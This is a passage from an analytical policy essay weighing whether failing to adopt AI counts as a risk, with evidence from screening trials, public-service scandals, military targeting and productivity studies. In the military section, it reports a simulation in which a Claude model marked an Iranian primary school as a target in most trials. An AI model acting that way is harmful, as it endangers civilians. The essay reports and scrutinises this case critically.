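A gap between the rankings and the rules does not necessarily mean that policy has failed. Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi experts how bad each risk could be, not which risks governments could reduce most cheaply. A legislature might sensibly begin with a modest risk that it knows how to fix. But that would hardly explain why so few AI documents cover power centralisation, which experts have ranked near the top in two separate polls. Several other explanations are possible, some with better evidence than others.

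Lawmakers find it easier to write rules on AI and privacy when they already have privacy law to build on. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tentatively suggests that this, along with how long policymakers have been discussing a subject, helps explain why rules cover some risks more than others. The explanation fits privacy and security well, but it fits power centralisation and environmental harm badly, since competition law and environmental law are both well established. Perhaps existing laws have the opposite effect there, because legislators leave the problem to agencies that already deal with it. None of these studies properly tests an explanation that can account for both high and low coverage.

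Governments may write most about what they control. The evidence is indirect but reasonably good. Public administration got the most coverage of any sector in the pilot, perhaps because officials find it easiest to regulate their own use of AI. The state committees concentrated on bias and transparency, where a state can set requirements for the software it buys. They largely ignored weapons, which most people would regard as a job for the federal government. Market power and competition between countries are even further outside a state's control. However, California's SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a state can go further if it is ambitious enough and has most of the leading companies within its borders.

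Laws take time to cover new risks, which clearly helps to explain the bottom of the list. AI welfare and interactions between several AI systems have the least coverage in the map, and researchers have barely covered them either. Each appeared in only 3% of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used. But novelty doesn't explain the neglect of power centralisation, which 41% of those documents discussed, or of environmental harm, which 38% discussed.

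**Lobbying.** Companies have an interest in keeping AI legislation from addressing their market power, and they have had plenty of access to the people writing it. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed the state's committee came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry appears to have played a more central role than other outside groups in most of the committees.

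Access does not prove influence, though. Discrimination and transparency were among the most common subjects in the reports, even though new rules on them would cost companies money, while weapons and loss of control, which the leading AI companies discuss openly, were not mentioned. One would expect the opposite if lobbying decided what the reports left out. Lobbying more plausibly explains only the omission of power centralisation. A researcher could test this by checking whether committees that heard from more companies wrote less about market power, but with only 18 reports, three of which raise the subject, the result would probably be inconclusive.

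## The argument that failing to adopt AI is a risk

Neither the Delphi study's 24 risks nor the UN poll's 14 areas included using AI too little, so the two expert polls do not measure how much experts worry about it. Several official bodies, however, call underuse a risk or a threat.

### Where official bodies make the claim

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI4People*, their proposed ethical framework for AI in Europe, that underusing AI creates "opportunity costs", while overusing or misusing it creates "risks". But in the same passage they called it "a broad risk" that people might underuse AI for fear of overusing or misusing it. The two statements are compatible if the opportunity cost is the missed benefit and the risk is the chance that society will miss it out of fear. The causes of underuse they named included misconceived regulation, low investment and a public backlash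 like the one against genetically modified crops.

Several European Parliament publications describe underuse of AI as a risk. *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019) puts "unnecessary underuse" first among the challenges of AI, on the grounds that the whole debate is meant to benefit society, but adds that this does not mean supporting AI at all costs. A Parliament study (2020) describes a balance between underuse, which misses opportunities, and overuse, in which people apply AI to tasks it does badly. The Parliament's guide for the general public, *Artificial intelligence threats and opportunities*, lists underuse first in its section on threats and calls it "a major threat".

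The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributed missed uses (benefits of AI that people fail to take up or share) to a lack of trust or to gaps in skills and institutions. Its table of risks lists both "underuse of AI" and "overuse" under the economy. The body based its poll on this table but left out both entries.

*How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* (OECD, 2025) gives the fullest official account. It lists five risks of AI in government: ethical risks, operational risks, exclusion, public resistance and inaction. Inaction means a government delays using AI, incurs avoidable costs and falls further behind private companies in capability. One cause is "analysis paralysis", a fear of getting AI wrong that holds up even low-risk projects. In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70% of countries had used AI to improve their internal processes,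 but only 33% had used it to improve the design and delivery of policy. The low figure for policy work shows underuse only if the missing projects would have been worthwhile.

The claim that failing to adopt AI is a risk covers at least four arguments. People may lose benefits that AI could give them, a country may fall behind its rivals, attackers may use AI against defenders who don't, and poorer people and countries may be left out. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

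### Missed benefits

The simplest argument assumes that an AI tool does a task better than the current method, that an organisation could start using it at a reasonable cost, and that people lose something important until it does. Floridi et al. and the OECD both make this argument. The OECD quotes Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which said that the slow spread of AI "translates into unnecessary deaths and costs".

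That quotation is weak support for a claim about today's tools. The OECD acknowledges that it dates from 2014 but says its conclusion still holds, especially in government. But it gives no count of the deaths, and a 2014 judgement predates the systems now on sale. Showing that a hospital is causing deaths by waiting to adopt AI requires evidence about a particular tool and a particular disease.

Missed benefits also vary greatly in importance. *Particip-AI* (2024), a method for surveying the public about future uses of AI, includes labels for the harms of not using AI. Some cover death, injury and poor health. Others cover inefficiency, slower innovation and lost chances for personal growth, and one covers things that people would achieve without AI, but more slowly. A politician who cites avoidable deaths to justify faster adoption in general is using the most serious harms to justify even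 those uses of AI that would prevent only minor ones.

The argument is stronger for public services than for most private firms. A firm that ignores a useful tool loses money and customers to its competitors, so it already has a reason to adopt the tool. When a hospital ignores a useful tool, such as a better test, the patient suffers and may never find out that it existed. That is a good reason for someone outside the hospital to check whether it is missing useful tools.

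It is less clear that fear explains the delay. The OECD believes that governments concentrate too much on preventing harm, and its *AI in Government* repeats that this can deter safe and valuable uses. But the same page lists nine obstacles to adoption, and only one is mainly about risk aversion. The rest include too few skilled staff, poor data, old computer systems, uncertain costs and trials that nobody extends. If a hospital's computers cannot run the scan-reading tool, persuading its managers to worry less about bias will not help it detect more cancers.

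### Falling behind rivals

Politicians more often argue that other countries will use AI to become richer and more powerful, and that latecomers will struggle to catch up. In March 2022, after 18 months of inquiries, a special committee of the European Parliament warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership (IEU Monitoring, 2022). The full Parliament approved the committee's report that May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*. The report also called for a balance with fundamental rights, so members who voted for it did not necessarily want the EU to move faster on AI.

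The member who wrote it, the German conservative Axel Voss, put the argument more strongly in his *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022), which describes falling further behind as a danger to prosperity and "a major threat to our democracy". Voss blames legal uncertainty, poor access to data, a lack of funding and skills, heavy regulation and Brexit, among other things.

Kendall (2026) makes this argument about Britain in *Prepare or decline*, writing that the country "must prepare for this future or face the risk of decline". She published the essay on November 30 as a member of parliament. She had left the post of technology secretary in July, according to *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026). Kendall compares AI with earlier technologies, arguing that Britain benefited from leading the Industrial Revolution but fell behind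 when it failed to take the opportunities of the internet.

Kendall treats safety as compatible with adopting AI. In the essay, Kendall asks the government to commit to keeping humans ultimately in control of AI, and calls for independent checks on companies' safety claims and openness about serious incidents. Kendall also points out that British law alone cannot protect people in Britain, because a dangerous system abroad could harm them. Kendall therefore wants Britain to have enough weight in the industry to influence the rules.

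The current minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, is a poor example of someone who holds this view. Narayan complained in October about "doomerism" in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome, but someone can dislike gloom without believing that slow adoption is dangerous. In a speech at Imperial College that month, Narayan hoped AI would discover medicines, give care workers more time with people and make businesses more productive, but also called public safety a "non-negotiable priority".

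Much of the evidence for falling behind concerns who builds AI rather than who uses it. Kendall notes that American venture capitalists invested $194 billion in AI last year, more than six times the total for the EU and the UK combined. Voss complains that much of the innovation happens outside Europe. But a country with hardly any AI companies could still use AI everywhere. A British hospital, for example, can find just as many cancers with an American tool as with a British one.

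A government may have good reason to want its own AI industry, since a foreign supplier could raise prices or withdraw its product. Kendall wants more "sovereign control" and a clear target for public bodies to buy British technology. Pursuing these aims can conflict with rapid adoption. If British products are not ready, the quickest way for a department to use more AI is to buy it from abroad, which would increase the dependence Kendall wants to reduce.

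Another weakness of the argument is that every country can make it at once. If they all speed up, their order may stay the same while they take more chances with unsafe systems. The Delphi experts rated this kind of race among the most severe risks. So a minister who cites falling behind as a risk ought to consider how much the policy response would add to the race. Using a proven tool in hospitals probably adds very little, but rushing the release of a new frontier model could add a lot.

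The OECD argues that a government that doesn't use AI will fall behind the private sector and become less able to regulate the technology, because its officials won't understand it. This is plausible, but governments can learn about AI in other ways. The AI Security Institute gained its expertise by employing specialists to test models, which did not require automating benefit decisions.

### Attackers who use AI

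Criminals can use AI against an organisation even if it avoids AI itself. Narayan made a similar point about countries in October, saying that Britain cannot be "an isolated island" because developers now openly distribute increasingly capable models. Refusing to use AI may also leave defenders slower than their attackers.

The premise about attackers has good support. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange from the committee hearing at which Burnham spoke about self-improving AI. The MP Liam Byrne said committee members had worried for some time about AI giving criminals and hostile states "a new toolkit", and asked how the government would upgrade the country's defences. Burnham responded by proposing a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. The recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows what could be at stake, since the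 department has the largest budget in government, about £320 billion in 2025–26, according to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026).

None of this shows that the defenders' problem was too little AI. In September, Ahmed reported Narayan's call for countries to "harden and build defenses". A department can do much of that without AI, for example by replacing old software or keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. If attackers got in with a stolen password, a second login check might have stopped them more cheaply than any AI product. Without a standard way to judge AI security tools, a nervous organisation could easily buy a bad one.

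Where AI tools work, though, the case for pressing organisations to adopt them is stronger in cybersecurity than in most other fields. A shop that does without an AI scheduling assistant mainly hurts itself, but a supplier with weak security can let an intruder into the systems of everyone it works with, even though they had no say in the decision.

The argument only supports using AI for defence. Each AI system a department installs is another system to protect, and the OECD warns that attackers could manipulate such systems into making wrong decisions. Floridi and colleagues add that if people lose their skills because AI does the work, a society becomes more vulnerable when the AI fails or is attacked. A department could sensibly decide to use more AI in its security team and less in its claims office.

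Governments may also have less catching up to do on security than in other areas. The OECD says cybersecurity is one of the areas where governments have adopted AI most.

### People and countries left out

The UN's advisory body is mainly concerned with people who would use AI if they could. It assumes that AI will bring large benefits, that access depends on money, infrastructure and skills, and that countries lacking these will fall further behind without help. The New Delhi Declaration, which India drafted as host and China endorsed, expresses the same concern without calling it a risk.

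Money for socially useful AI goes mostly to richer countries. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cites a McKinsey analysis of grants for AI projects that support the Sustainable Development Goals, drawn from a database of mostly American foundations. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10% of the grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. Private investors gave companies in those countries 25% of their funding for similar purposes, but most of it went to China. Companies in the other developing countries made up 7% of the sample and received 3% of the money. The analysis classified organisations by the location of their headquarters, so it may miss work that an American charity funds in Kenya.

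Language is another barrier. The OECD found that 59% of the open-source training datasets on the Hugging Face platform were in English. If a ministry adopts a chatbot that works badly in the local language, the country will use more AI but people may get worse answers than they did from a clerk.

A clinic that goes without a scan-reading tool because it cannot afford one, or has no reliable electricity to run it, is not being too cautious, so calling this a failure to adopt is misleading. The advisory body's proposed remedies, such as a global fund for AI and a network to build skills, would put most of the burden on those who already have the technology.

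Some of the harm comes from AI adoption in other countries. The advisory body reproduces a list in which the International Finance Corporation, a development lender, warns that AI could make the traditional route to growth through exports obsolete. Factory workers in a poor country could then lose their jobs because companies in rich countries adopted AI, however much their own country used it.

The same thing can happen within a rich country. When Norway digitised and automated its child benefit, most parents began to receive the money without applying. Those who still had to apply by hand were disproportionately people with low incomes. The OECD classes such cases as exclusion, separately from inaction. It is right to do so, because a government can make exclusion worse by adopting AI quickly.

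### How the arguments fare under the two definitions of risk

Whether any of this counts as risk depends on whether the word means the probability and severity of harm or, as in the ISO standard, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Here is how some typical cases come out:

| Case | Risk of harm? | Effect of uncertainty on objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital has no scan-reading tool and may miss treatable cancers | Yes | Yes, if early diagnosis is an objective |
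| A planning office without AI may take six weeks over a permit instead of one | Only if the delay hurts someone | Yes, if speed is an objective |
| A country's firms may grow more slowly than their rivals | Only if people end up worse off in a way that counts as harm | Yes, if growth or leadership is an objective |
| Criminals may use AI to break into a department with weak defences | Yes | Yes |
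| A poor country cannot afford AI for its clinics | Yes, if patients may go untreated | Yes, if the country or a donor has set a goal for their health |

Under the definition based on harm, failing to adopt AI is a risk only where it leaves people exposed to injury or loss. The cyberattack fits this definition most clearly. It would also have met the narrower wording of the 2025 safety report, because the attacker uses AI.

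Falling behind is hardest to count as a risk under the harm definition, because a country that grows by 1% while its neighbour grows by 2% has still become richer. The threat to democracy that Voss cites would certainly be a harm, but someone would have to explain how slow adoption leads to it.

The ISO definition is weak here because it includes almost everything. If a government makes leading the world in AI an objective, any delay becomes a risk, even if it leaves nobody worse off than before. However, the definition does require uncertainty. Suppose a hospital decides against the tool and expects to miss 20 cancers a year as a result. If it does miss 20, that is the outcome it expected, so "opportunity cost", the term Floridi and colleagues used, describes the loss better than "risk".

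The Orange Book offers a more useful test when it warns against stating a risk as the opposite of an objective. "We might fail to adopt AI" does not pass because it only reverses the objective of adopting AI. A proper entry for the hospital might be that it has too few radiologists, so they miss small tumours in busy weeks and patients start treatment late.

The risk in that entry is late diagnosis, and the entry doesn't mention AI. The scan-reading tool is one possible response, along with hiring another radiologist or sending scans to a hospital with spare staff. The tool may well prove to be the best of these, but calling its absence the risk would have assumed this before anyone compared them.

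### Does the label help to sell AI?

When a company pitches a tool to a hospital by saying it finds more cancers, the hospital can ask to see the trial results. But if the company can persuade people that not buying the tool endangers patients, a manager who hesitates starts to look negligent. The burden of proof then shifts from the company to the hospital, which has to justify going without the tool.

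Some warnings of danger do appear alongside requests for business. Kendall's essay warns of decline, then calls for "radically increasing support for British AI", including public contracts. *AI4People* had 13 authors, three of whom worked for IBM, Naver (a technology company) or DigitalEurope (a trade association), though most of the others were academics.

A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, and the UN and the OECD do not sell AI products. Vaccine makers profit when governments warn about the danger of going unvaccinated, but the danger is real. However, governments issue those warnings only for vaccines that have passed large trials. The comparison therefore supports the case for AI tools with similar evidence behind them, but gives little support to a general campaign to use more AI.

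### Are the benefits more certain than the harms?

Some versions of the argument assume that adoption will succeed. The OECD describes costs that a government could have avoided with AI's "successful adoption", but a government deciding whether to buy a system doesn't know whether it will succeed. Floridi and colleagues go further and explicitly take "use" to mean good uses of AI, which makes underuse bad by default because it means too little of something good. A hospital considering a supplier's offer still has to work out whether accepting it would be use or overuse.

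Both international bodies admit that the evidence is incomplete. The OECD notes that the benefits of AI in government are hard to demonstrate and that few projects are rigorously evaluated or compared with alternatives. In a footnote, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI asks for experts in each field to assess the claimed benefits rigorously.

Supporters of adoption can fairly reply that many of the harms are uncertain too. Governments take precautions against AI-assisted biological weapons, although nobody has yet used one. It would be inconsistent to accept forecasts of harm while demanding proof of every benefit. If governments instead discounted both for uncertainty, the case for adoption would remain strong only for tools that researchers have tested well.

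The OECD's most careful wording refers to uses with high benefits and low risks, which hardly anyone would oppose. But these uses are hard to identify. A department has to analyse a system to learn that it is low-risk, so some of what looks like analysis paralysis may be work that safe adoption requires.

### Who gains and who bears the harm?

The claim that "society" underuses AI leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. When a welfare office adopts software to select claims for fraud checks, the office saves time and the supplier gets paid. If the software is biased, the harm falls on families who lose their income while they wait for an appeal. Someone who looks only at the total gains and losses could still count this as a success.

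Recalling the factory inspectors of 1833, Narayan said in the speech that when technology changes the balance of power, government "has to protect those who bear the costs". The UN's advisory body likewise wants policymakers to ask who is at risk, where they are and who should be accountable. The fraud software is harder to defend by pointing to the average claimant if policymakers ask these questions.

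But slow adoption also harms people, and they are harder to identify. A family that a biased system wrongly accuses may eventually learn what happened and go to a journalist. A patient usually has no reason to suspect that a better tool would have found their tumour, and that patient may well be someone who could not afford a private clinic with newer equipment. The objection is therefore a good reason to identify who loses from adoption and who loses from delay, but it doesn't justify ignoring the harm from delay.

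### When people refuse

People sometimes decline to use AI for reasons that more information would not change. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, describes three kinds of ethical concern. Developers may expect a system to harm society, for example by destroying jobs. They may think its purpose is wrong, as with some weapons, or object to harm done while building it. A developer who stops for one of these reasons has not necessarily failed.

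The OECD's classification leaves less room for such decisions, since it counts public resistance itself as a risk. The OECD attributes this resistance partly to people misunderstanding AI. It cites research in which people rejected automated decisions even when the AI did better than humans, and lost trust in an AI system after a single failure while forgiving similar mistakes by people. If misunderstanding were the only cause, governments would mainly need to inform the public better.

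The OECD also traces resistance to scandals in which governments' use of AI did harm, and to systems whose decisions people cannot challenge. Someone who has read about wrongly denied benefits and therefore distrusts the next system may be judging the evidence quite well. Preferring a human decision-maker can also be reasonable, because a claimant may want to be able to argue with the person who decides.

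The earlier European documents handle refusal better. Floridi and colleagues limit their complaint to underuse for "the wrong reasons", such as ignorance or excessive reaction, and the European Parliament's 2019 paper opposes only underuse that is "unnecessary". Both qualifications allow for good reasons to refuse, but they don't settle who decides which reasons are good. The comparison with genetically modified crops shows why that matters. One person may oppose the crops because they misunderstand the science, and another because a few companies would control the seed. More information might change the first person's mind, but the second person's objection is political and deserves to be answered as such.

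Safeguards may do more for adoption than reassurance. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, warns that without usable guidance a single scandal could stifle innovation, reduce public acceptance and leave society with significant opportunity costs. The OECD reports that people who know more about how their government uses AI, and have more say in it, tend to trust it more. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that trustworthy governments are more willing to explain themselves. But it is consistent with cases where people withdrew their data after public backlash against AI projects, which left those projects with less of it to use.

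## What delay has cost and what hasty adoption has cost

The harm from delay is easiest to estimate where researchers have measured what a tool does for the people it is supposed to help. They have done this well in breast screening but only occasionally in public services. Most of the evidence from war is secret, and economic figures are plentiful but hard to interpret.

### Medicine

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but they still miss some cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then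 sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the main results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
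| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

About 1.5% of healthy women in each group got a false positive, so the extra detections did not come from raising more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%.

The fall in cancers between screenings is much less certain. These cancers are often aggressive, so preventing them is a key test of a screening programme. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to check that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and AI met that standard. ecancer's headline claim that AI led to fewer aggressive and advanced cancers goes further than the evidence.

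If the result held elsewhere, a programme without the tool would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening per million women (5.0 per 1,000, compared with 6.4 with AI), but this figure overstates the harm from delay. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Radiologists might have caught some of them at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have made the woman ill. The fall in cancers found between screenings was about 200 per million women, and the true figure could be zero. Two years is also too short to show whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

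The saving in radiologists' time is better established, and it matters because many screening programmes are short of staff. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. A health service that delays adopting AI has more than one scarce specialist reading scans that one could have read alone.

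Other programmes have reported encouraging but mostly smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, puts the Swedish increase in detection at 29%. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In another trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised it by only 4%. The review gives an average of 13% for the three but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in everyday use rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. These women were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

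Health services that waited for the full Swedish results had a defensible reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the interim analysis covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. Waiting for more data meant that some women were diagnosed later than they could have been, but it also gave hospitals a much better basis for buying the tool.

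Waiting for perfect evidence would mean waiting indefinitely, because suppliers keep changing the product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends introducing AI cautiously, with tested tools and continuous monitoring.

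American hospitals took less care with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds had adopted a model developed by Epic, which sells electronic health records, by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. Epic had reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan's records of about 38,000 hospital stays, it did so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

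The Michigan study did not count patients whom the model harmed, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it. But alerts during almost one in five hospital stays take up a lot of attention, and staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. The hospitals could have found this problem by testing the model on their own past records before using it, which would have delayed adoption by months at most.

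### Public services

Governments try out many AI systems but put far fewer into general use. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 uses of AI in the EU's public sector, 58% of which were still planned, in development or on trial. In a Latin American database, 70% of projects were already in use, but the database relies on public information, which is less likely to cover early-stage projects. The OECD thinks more projects should have moved beyond trials by now, especially since most governments still favour older kinds of AI over the latest models.

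A pilot that goes nowhere is not necessarily a loss. By some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects, and the point of a trial is to find the failures cheaply. The loss comes when a good tool stalls for reasons unrelated to how well it works, and the OECD describes several:

- In the UK, 70% of government bodies reported a lack of skills as a barrier, and contractors can cost three to four times as much per person as employees.
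- Agencies may wait months for permission to use each other's data.
- Tax authorities find trials cheap, but costs can rise steeply when a tool spreads to more offices.
- Procurement officials avoid AI where the rules don't mention it, for fear that a losing bidder will challenge the result.
- Governments often impose the same demanding checks on low-risk projects as on dangerous ones.

Some successful uses of AI suggest what people lose through such delays. In Peru, an AI system cut the time needed to draft a protection order for a victim of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the US disaster agency used AI to cut the number of buildings needing human damage checks from more than a million to 77,000. Courts without the Peruvian tool may well leave victims unprotected for longer, but a judge still has to consider each case, so the tool will not shorten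 the wait by as much as it shortens the drafting.

A UK government review that the OECD quotes found that only 8% of the government's AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% had forecast their costs. Some of the projects without measured benefits may be excellent, but nobody can say how much would be lost by delaying them.

British ministers nevertheless put the cost of delay at £45 billion a year. The press release *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings* presented this as money the country was already losing. By May 2026, the government was describing the figure more cautiously. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, called it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", as Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026) records. Up to £36 billion of it would come from simplifying and automating services,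 and only some of that work requires AI.

The £45bn savings estimate has no deadline. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that a government note said the savings would come "over the long term". It also reports that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was concerned that they rested partly on extrapolations and assumptions. The Treasury left the figure out of its 2025 Spending Review and called it a long-term estimate in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Onwurah's committee later listed it under "hype" in *Rewiring the state* (2026) and complained that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants.

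Gareth Davies, who heads the UK's National Audit Office, told Parliament that departments need to be open about their costs before they can gain from AI, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, had found in *Government services* (2025) that departments track overall spending but don't know in detail what individual services cost. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government said in October that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for spending on digital projects. A department that doesn't know what a service costs today cannot tell how much AI would save, so it cannot tell how much it loses by waiting.

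The best-known cases of haste in public services involved less AI than people often assume. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI in the modern sense. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they truthfully reported no income. They then received a demand to repay benefits or prove that they had not been overpaid.

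Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government averaged welfare recipients' income to calculate debts, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before it began that averaging income did not fit the law, so more time would have helped only if officials had used it to act on the warning.

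Machine learning played a limited part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications without being told why the model had picked them.

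But many of the families came under suspicion through officials' own investigations. Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit, which drove some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A more accurate model would have wrongly selected fewer families, but it would not have made the repayments less harsh.

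Both scandals are therefore better evidence about automating decisions against people who cannot easily challenge them than about AI in general. They provide little evidence about a tool that drafts protection orders for a judge to review, but they are relevant to any plan to use AI to cut benefit fraud. One claim made for such plans is that analysing government data could save the UK up to £6 billion a year. The Public Accounts Committee doubted that all public bodies were equipped to achieve those savings (Computer Weekly, 2026).

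### Military targeting

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

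The accounts agree that American intelligence about the site was out of date. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

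How much the AI contributed to the error is still in dispute. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that relying too much on AI was one cause, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. Erfan's (2026) headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. The Pentagon had not published the review by late November, so outsiders could not check its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired American general, a person made the final decision.

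The role of Anthropic's model Claude, which was reportedly running within Maven at the time, is even less clear. In June, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) described a simulation in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in about 70% of trials. That is a good reason to distrust such a model with targeting, but the simulation cannot show what happened in February.

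Even if a human made the final decision, AI may still have been to blame, because people can rely too heavily on a system's advice. The OECD notes that some government systems make officials justify in writing any decision to depart from that advice. An analyst with a long list of recommended targets and little time may approve a bad one without properly checking it. If the Pentagon's investigators are right about overreliance, the mistake was to remove human checks before the data was good enough to do without them.

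Supporters of military AI can argue that slower targeting also leads to deaths, because an enemy has longer to attack, and that better analysis might spare civilians. Both arguments are plausible. Testing them would require comparing error rates with and without the software, and the necessary figures are not public.

### The economy

The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries best prepared for it. After ten years, output per worker in those countries would be about 2.5% to 6% higher than without AI. If one of them started a year late and then followed the same path, it would produce roughly 0.25% to 0.6% less each year until it caught up. In a £1 trillion economy, that would be a loss of £2.5 billion to £6 billion a year.

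That is a substantial sum, but far from the ruin that some warnings about falling behind suggest. The estimate could be too low, because it dates from 2024 and models have improved greatly since. The OECD also cites much larger forecasts, including a tenfold rise in world output over the coming decades. The cost of a year's delay therefore depends almost entirely on which forecast one believes.

Newer official projections remain modest. Australia's Treasury published long-term estimates in September 2026. Bill Browne wrote in The New Daily (*Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story*, 2026) that they project enough gains from AI "to roughly maintain the status quo". Browne was disputing the government's claims about AI, but the projections are the government's own. Early in 2026, economists published a survey of several thousand executives in the United States,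 the UK, Germany and Australia, whose firms expected AI to raise their productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years.

Studies of firms and workers disagree about the gains so far:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Customer support staff at one company | 15% more issues resolved an hour |
| European firms, studied by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and other institutions (2026) | Productivity about 4% higher after adoption |
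| 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, studied by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) | About 3% of working time saved, with no clear effect on pay or hours |
| Executives in the four-country survey (2026) | More than 80% reported no effect on productivity in the past three years |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The first comes from a task that suits AI unusually well, while the others are averages that include work AI may barely affect. Saved time also raises a firm's output only if employees use it for something valuable. Australia's Treasury calculated that a licence for an AI assistant would pay for itself if it freed a mid-level official for 13 minutes of more valuable work a week. That benefit disappears if the official spends those minutes correcting the assistant's mistakes.

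The OECD notes that firms using AI tend to be more productive and grow faster than others, but warns against concluding that AI is the cause. Suppose well-managed firms produce £110,000 per worker and badly managed ones £100,000, and only the well-managed firms buy an AI tool, which turns out to be useless. In a survey the next year, adopters would still be 10% more productive than non-adopters, the same gap as before they bought the tool.

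Comparing growth rates instead of levels doesn't solve the problem, because well-managed firms may already have been growing faster. Firms that adopt AI often buy new computers, reorganise departments and hire skilled staff at the same time, and any of these could explain the improvement. A simple comparison could also make a useful tool look harmful, because a struggling firm may turn to AI as a last resort, and even a successful one may lose output for a year or two while its staff learn the new system.

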